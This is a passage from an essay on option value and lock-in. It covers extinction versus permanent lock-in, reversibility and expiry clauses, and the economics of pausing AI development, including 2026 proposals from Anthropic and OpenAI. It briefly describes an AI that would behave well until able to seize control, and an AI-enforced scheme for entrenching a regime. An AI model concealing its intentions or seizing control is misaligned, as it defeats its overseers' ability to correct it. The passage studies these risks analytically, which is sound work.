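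The objection is also weaker when a future is bad because of honest mistakes rather than malice. Slavery lasted for millennia, but societies that had profited from it eventually abolished it without ending civilization. The model leaves out this kind of reform. If people who notice that a future is bad can raise its value to +1, the option adds 2qr, twice as much as before. That is still only 0.04 when q is 40 percent and r is 5 percent.

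One commenter on Winston's post complained that its title could make readers think that keeping options open never works. The post's objection undermines the case for preventing extinction specifically. Preventing extinction mostly leaves r unchanged, whereas making it harder for a dictator to seize permanent control raises r. With q at 40 percent, raising r from 5 to 15 percent adds 0.04 to the value of survival. If extinction is otherwise unlikely, that is worth about as much as cutting the probability of extinction by 18 percentage points. The model doesn't show which is easier, and nobody has a good way of measuring r.

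Another problem is that the people who make humanity's later decisions may have different values from those who kept the options open. The woman choosing a first job in the previous section, by contrast, will make the later decision herself. A second commenter on Winston's post trusts the argument most when the options are his own, because he expects humanity as a whole to choose differently from him, and often to choose the opposite. He thinks reflective humans might accept enormous s-risks in exchange for enormous benefits, or might endorse harsh retribution. The value of r therefore depends on whose judgment of "bad" one uses. People with unusual values should expect r to be lower, since their descendants may not consider the same outcomes bad and so may not try to stop them.

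Extinction may also be less final than the argument assumes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than half, provided most other mammals survive. If no species did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are treated as even, the probability that the region stays empty is 25 percent. Preventing human extinction is then worth about 75 percent less than it first appears, assuming the replacements would be as good as humans on average. These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, and neither outcome would let humans reverse their own extinction. But they make the comparison with an empty universe less secure.

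### How AI or space settlement could end the choice

Humanity could survive and still lose the ability to change course. Lock-in is a state in which particular values, institutions or rulers become very hard to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. They argue that AI-run institutions could preserve detailed values and competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

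MacAskill sets out how this might work for a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI authority over the military and the police, which by then consist of machines.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. It regularly loads the original copy and uses it to check that later versions still have the same goals.

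American judges argue over what James Madison meant. With the last step, they could in effect ask him.

No past regime has lasted nearly this long, which is a reason to doubt that one could. MacAskill replies that the causes of past upheaval could disappear. Dictators die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new inventions disrupt their plans. A ruler who could live indefinitely as a digital mind, or fill the government with copies of himself, would escape the first two problems. If people can choose the values of the beings that replace them, a regime may not need to suppress dissent, because nobody will want to rebel. Lasting control is therefore conceivable, but it depends on AI keeping its goals with great precision and on no outsider being strong enough to interfere.

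Space settlement could have a similar effect without a world ruler. MacAskill and Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), suggest that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it even against a much richer attacker, because the attacker would have to cross light-years. If so, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely and govern it by their own values.

An early lead closer to Earth could also matter. In October 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter summarised research by Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse on whether the first country to industrialise space could shut others out. Occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would raise a rival's costs by only about 5 to 7 percent. Shooting down rivals' rockets at launch would be far more effective, though they estimate that a system to attempt it would cost roughly $150 billion to $390 billion to set up. They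 put the chance that a lead in space would give one power complete domination at about 5 percent, and think a large but recoverable lead is much more likely.

MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Nobody can test these figures, but lock-in would be a serious concern even if it were much less likely.

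### The lock-in paradox

A society that wants to keep its options open has to stop its members from closing them off. During a long reflection, a single group could send self-replicating probes to other galaxies and put those galaxies permanently out of everyone else's reach. Someone would have to prevent this everywhere for as long as the reflection lasted. The economist Robin Hanson called the proposal a "crazy bad idea", and the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *long reflection* lists his 2021 criticism. A world government strong enough to enforce the reflection would itself be dangerous, and it might never allow the reflection to end.

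In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes a lock-in paradox, in which society may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

In a hypothetical example from MacAskill and Assadi, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If the future without that government is worth 1 given survival, avoiding extinction gains 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the worse future loses 0.05, so the government does more harm than good. MacAskill and Assadi chose these numbers to illustrate the point, and with a 10 percent chance of extinction the government would do more good than harm.

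Making commitments expire is one way to soften the paradox. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years. Similarly, governments founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent terms five years later. Starting with temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States.

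An expiry date protects people only if they are still free to refuse renewal when the date arrives. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and has AI that can make his rule permanent before those 20 years end. A temporary world government could entrench itself in the same way. Expiry clauses therefore work best where power is already divided, as it was with Intelsat but might not be after a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

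### Whether openness is enough

In 2018, MacAskill wanted to "punt" the question of where society should ultimately be going. He thought society should reach safety, keep as many options open as possible and take as long as it needed to decide. He also thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI, however clever, to work out what is right and then do it.

In his recent work, he argues for doing more than keeping options open. *How to Make the Future Better* separates measures that keep options open, such as preventing autocracy and delaying claims to resources in space, from measures that steer the future, such as deciding who governs superintelligent AI and what rights AI systems should have. Some decisions will be made whether or not anybody feels ready, so he and Assadi want people to improve the lock-ins that do occur as well as avoid bad ones.

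In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill calls the intermediate goal "viatopia", a society on course for a near-best future, even if its people don't yet know what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible version. Preserving options is on his provisional list of what such a society needs, but it would not be enough if people had no interest in moral questions. The list also includes very low catastrophic risk, people who are willing and able to examine their values, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

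This brings MacAskill closer to his critics, since most of these additions would raise r. But Gloor, DiGiovanni and Winston would still put some effort directly into preventing the worst outcomes, in case we never reach a viatopia. That seems right to anyone who thinks the worst futures are those in which the plan has already failed. MacAskill's approach appeals more to people who think even well-meaning societies could miss most of what is valuable by settling too early on the wrong idea of it.

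Writers also disagree about how long a society would have to stay open. Some now think that AI could compress the long reflection into months. Stefan Torges argued against this in *ForeWord* in November 2026. AI can greatly speed up learning facts, he thinks, but not changes in what people value. If an AI simulated someone's future reflection and told him that he would come to care above all about a certain crystalline structure, he would not care about it any more than before. He could hand his decisions to that simulated future self, but he would then live in a world built on values he doesn't share. If Torges is right, people who want to do their own reflecting will need at least a human lifetime, and AI could close off that choice long before then.

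## Delaying hard-to-reverse steps, including advanced AI

Keeping humanity's options open often means delaying a particular step. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) applies this idea to the effective altruism movement. If the movement grew large, allied itself with a political party or relaxed its standards of honesty, it would struggle to undo the change.

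### Why irreversible steps tend to happen eventually

Schubert and Garfinkel define the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as one divided by the direct cost of returning to A. The direct cost covers only the switch itself. If someone has built on a national park, the direct cost of restoring it would include demolishing the buildings and replanting the trees, but not the tax revenue lost when the businesses close.

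An apolitical movement can easily become political later, so it keeps most of the opportunities a political movement would have, such as working with an influential activist group. Becoming apolitical again is harder, so a movement that turns political loses the chance to recruit from across the political spectrum. It should still become political if that would be much more valuable than staying apolitical.

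A single decision to wait doesn't preserve an option for long. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that if a movement keeps getting the chance to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. At 5 percent a year, the option has about a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 years (0.95^20). At 1 percent a year, it has about the same chance of surviving a century. The result depends on that minimum, so if the movement could halve the risk every year, starting from 5 percent, it would have about a 90 percent chance of never taking the step. Rules and habits that make a step less and less likely therefore protect an option much better than repeated decisions to put it off.

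Effective altruists often use the argument more loosely. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, Michael Aird (writing as MichaelA, 2023) says he had often heard people argue that an action should wait because it is irreversible and can always be taken later. He offered three corrections, then reread the 2017 article and found that it already contained them.

Reversibility is a matter of degree, since many effects fade by themselves. In one example, campaigners think that drawing politicians' attention to an issue is 60 percent likely to be a good idea, 20 percent likely to be neutral and 20 percent likely to be bad. If it turns out badly, they can stop, and other priorities will gradually crowd the issue out. A good result counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. If the damage is permanent, acting now has an expected value of 0.4, while finding out first and acting only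 if it would help has an expected value of 0.6. The campaigners should therefore wait if waiting loses less than 0.2. If half the damage fades once they stop, the expected value of acting now rises to 0.5, and they should wait only if waiting loses less than 0.1.

Aird's other two corrections also came up in the factory example. Delay has a downside, especially when a government is only briefly open to a new policy, and it is only worthwhile if it brings better information or more favorable conditions. Aird thinks people usually learn more over time, but that conditions probably worsen more often than they improve.

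### When should AI developers wait?

Several campaigns have asked AI developers to wait until they know more. A 2023 open letter called on every AI lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety protocols. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

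A simple inequality shows what these proposals depend on. Waiting pays when

(1 − k) × p × d × L > c

Here k is the chance that others take the step anyway, p is the chance that it has a serious fault, d is the chance that waiting reveals the fault in time, L is the loss avoided, and c is the loss caused by delay. The left side is the value of learning while waiting, reduced by the chance that others take the step first.

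Let p be 10 percent and d be 20 percent, and measure L and c in years of the technology's benefits. If a serious fault would do as much harm as ten years without the technology, L is 10. When nobody else will take the step, waiting gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 years, so it is worth giving up about ten weeks of benefits to wait. When there is an 80 percent chance that others will go ahead, waiting gains 0.04 years, or about two weeks. People who think the fault could kill everyone will put L far above 10. At L = 1,000, it is worth giving up 20 years of benefits in the first case and 4 years in the second. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI comes from different views of L and k.

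k rises quickly with the number of developers who could take the step. If five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of going ahead during the wait, k is 67 percent. Schubert and Garfinkel connect this to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a group's least cautious member to decide for everyone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar point about the superintelligence statement, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. But k isn't fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could itself drive countries toward a moratorium.

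The inequality also leaves out the harm that waiting may do by letting a less careful developer finish first. Suppose a rival's version would have a 15 percent chance of a serious fault instead of 10 percent. With k at 80 percent and L at 10, waiting then adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4, ten times the 0.04 it gains. This assumes that a delay always puts the rival ahead. A developer with a long lead can wait for some time without losing it, and its example might persuade others to wait too.

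### Learning from time or from use

The economic models of AI adoption differ mainly in how people would learn of the danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and they keep suffering damage that increases with how powerful the technology has become. The planner learns simply by letting time pass, and every year without a disaster makes her more optimistic.

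A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the product of three things: the current risk of disaster, the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, and what it would lose if it couldn't. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore switch first. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

In the paper's numerical example, the planner starts with a 20 percent belief that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology will be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, her belief has fallen to about 8 percent. If output from the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should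 take almost 60. The better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth makes a disaster more harmful. Faster growth also reduces the loss from delay, because the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them.

The model doesn't justify a 40-year wait for AI. It requires growth to stay below the discount rate, here 4 percent, so it can't describe the explosive growth that some people expect from advanced AI. In the model, the technology also improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, so the result supports slow adoption of AI more than slow development, and would not by itself justify a pause in training.

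*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about AI's harms by adopting it, not by waiting, much as an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, would do damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful, and the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm, μ, is below one in three. If society can learn from adoption and abandon AI after one bad period, adopting it is worth

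1 − 3μ + 0.9(1 − μ) = 1.9 − 3.9μ

which is positive whenever μ is below about 49 percent. (The January 2024 draft prints a more permissive threshold, apparently because of a sign error, but this one follows from its payoffs.) If adoption is permanent, the same payoffs favor more caution:

| Best choice in the first period | If society can abandon AI | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | μ below 49% | μ below 21% |
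| Adopt partly | Never | μ from 21% to about 37% |
| Don't adopt | μ above 49% | μ above about 37% |

Even when adopting AI is permanent, the chance to learn can justify a limited trial at a level of risk that would otherwise rule AI out. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) suggest a compromise in which a regulator either allows immediate release or requires testing in a controlled setting. After testing, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

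Gans's assumption seems right for harms like misinformation and job losses. These may not become clear until many people use AI, but governments can respond to them afterwards. The assumption is much less plausible for an AI that would behave well until it was able to seize control. People would discover that fault through use only when they could no longer correct it. For such a fault, d depends on what researchers can learn beforehand from tests or from studying weaker systems.

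### The people who die while everyone waits

Nick Bostrom's earlier work argued for preserving humanity's options, but he has more recently examined the downsides of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition represents aging and disease, and superintelligence might be able to prevent the deaths they cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also write on AI risk, maintain that everyone will die if anyone builds it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

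Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only benefits and harms to people who already exist. His models include progress in safety research, a preference for earlier benefits and the better lives people might have after superintelligence. They suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off favors moving even sooner.

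A much simpler calculation than his shows why. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If superintelligence would save them, and everyone's life counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 5 points in the first year, and each later year's cut is half the previous one. Waiting three years is then worthwhile, but waiting a fourth is not, because it would cut the risk by only about 0.6 points.

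The answer changes if future people count. If extinction would also prevent the lives of a hundred times as many people as are alive today, a year's delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.007 points to be worthwhile. This ignores anything those later people would lose by the delay. Bostrom accepts this limitation. In a LessWrong comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He also agreed that people's wish for their children to have happy lives favors waiting longer, although concern for their parents favors going faster.

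Even someone who cares only about people alive today could doubt the calculation. It counts the deaths as a harm of delaying superintelligence, which is right only if superintelligence would prevent them and nothing else would. If researchers found a way to slow aging without superintelligence, delay would do much less harm. Bostrom has made a good case for including the harm of delay in the calculation, but a government that cares about future generations can't use his paper to decide when to go ahead.

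### Saving a pause for later

Bostrom found that the best plan under many of the assumptions he tried was to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", according to Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The reasoning is that researchers can learn more about a dangerous system when they can study something close to it. If they paused years earlier, with much weaker systems, they might learn little and use up political support.

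But competition may also be fiercest near the end. Suppose a pause now has a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault, and there is a 50 percent chance that others go ahead anyway. With p at 10 percent and L at 10 as before, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05. A later pause might have a 40 percent chance of revealing the fault but an 80 percent chance that others go ahead, for a gain of 0.08. If both pauses have equal downsides, pausing later is better unless the chance of missing the right moment is more than 37.5 percent. That could easily happen if progress suddenly speeds up, or if nobody has prepared the means to stop.

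This is a reason to build the ability to halt AI development before deciding whether to use it. Suppose that delay in the original example loses 0.1 in value. When k is 80 percent, waiting gains only 0.04, so it isn't worthwhile. If an enforceable agreement reduced k to 20 percent, waiting would gain 0.16, or 0.06 after subtracting the loss from delay. The agreement would be worth having if setting it up lost less than 0.06.

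In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the world may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the tools to do so. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

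In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how strict to be. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, better testing and security, and rules that officials can update quickly. They argue that these steps would barely slow innovation, and that governments can't build such capacity in a hurry once the danger is obvious.

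This seems a sensible use of option value, because the preparation requires little sacrifice compared with a halt and would be useful under many different policies. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that virtually anything is worth doing if it even marginally improves the odds of a good transition. A government could also use the power to stop AI work to favor its own AI projects or suppress its opponents, a risk similar to that of the world government discussed in the previous section. Reporting rules and testing carry much less of this risk than a standing power to shut companies down.

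### What one company's delay can achieve

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was a test of how much a single developer can do by waiting. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

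The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay gained the world much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group considers this slightly too low. Anthropic has continued its other research during the delay, so much of the work toward more capable systems goes on.

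That estimate measures the extra time everyone gets, but not what Anthropic learns or how much harder its model becomes to steal. Anthropic has very little control over when the world gets dangerous AI, but it has real control over when it trains its own model. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so six weeks spent protecting them could be worthwhile even if no rival slows down.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that the 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A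 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Few of those who want a pause think this is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after seeing the numbers. He wants the car to stop. Slowing down gives developers time to stop if they can recognize a dangerous model well before they build it, but otherwise it only delays the disaster.

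Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and to convince China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland's plan makes the initial pause partly reversible, but the plan's success depends heavily on how China responds, and a few months of delay by one American company provides little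 evidence about that.

OpenAI's proposal is meant to reduce k directly. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. A week earlier, Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested the industry use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It may be a convenient standard, but two models that predict text equally well can differ in how much damage they could do, for example because one has better tools.

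Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if someone independent decides when the safeguards are good enough, but it is a fair worry if the developers decide for themselves. Each threshold is another chance to take an irreversible step, as in Schubert and Garfinkel's argument. If the developers wrongly approve their own safeguards 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake over ten thresholds is about 40 percent. An outside reviewer who caught half of those mistakes would reduce it to about 22 percent.
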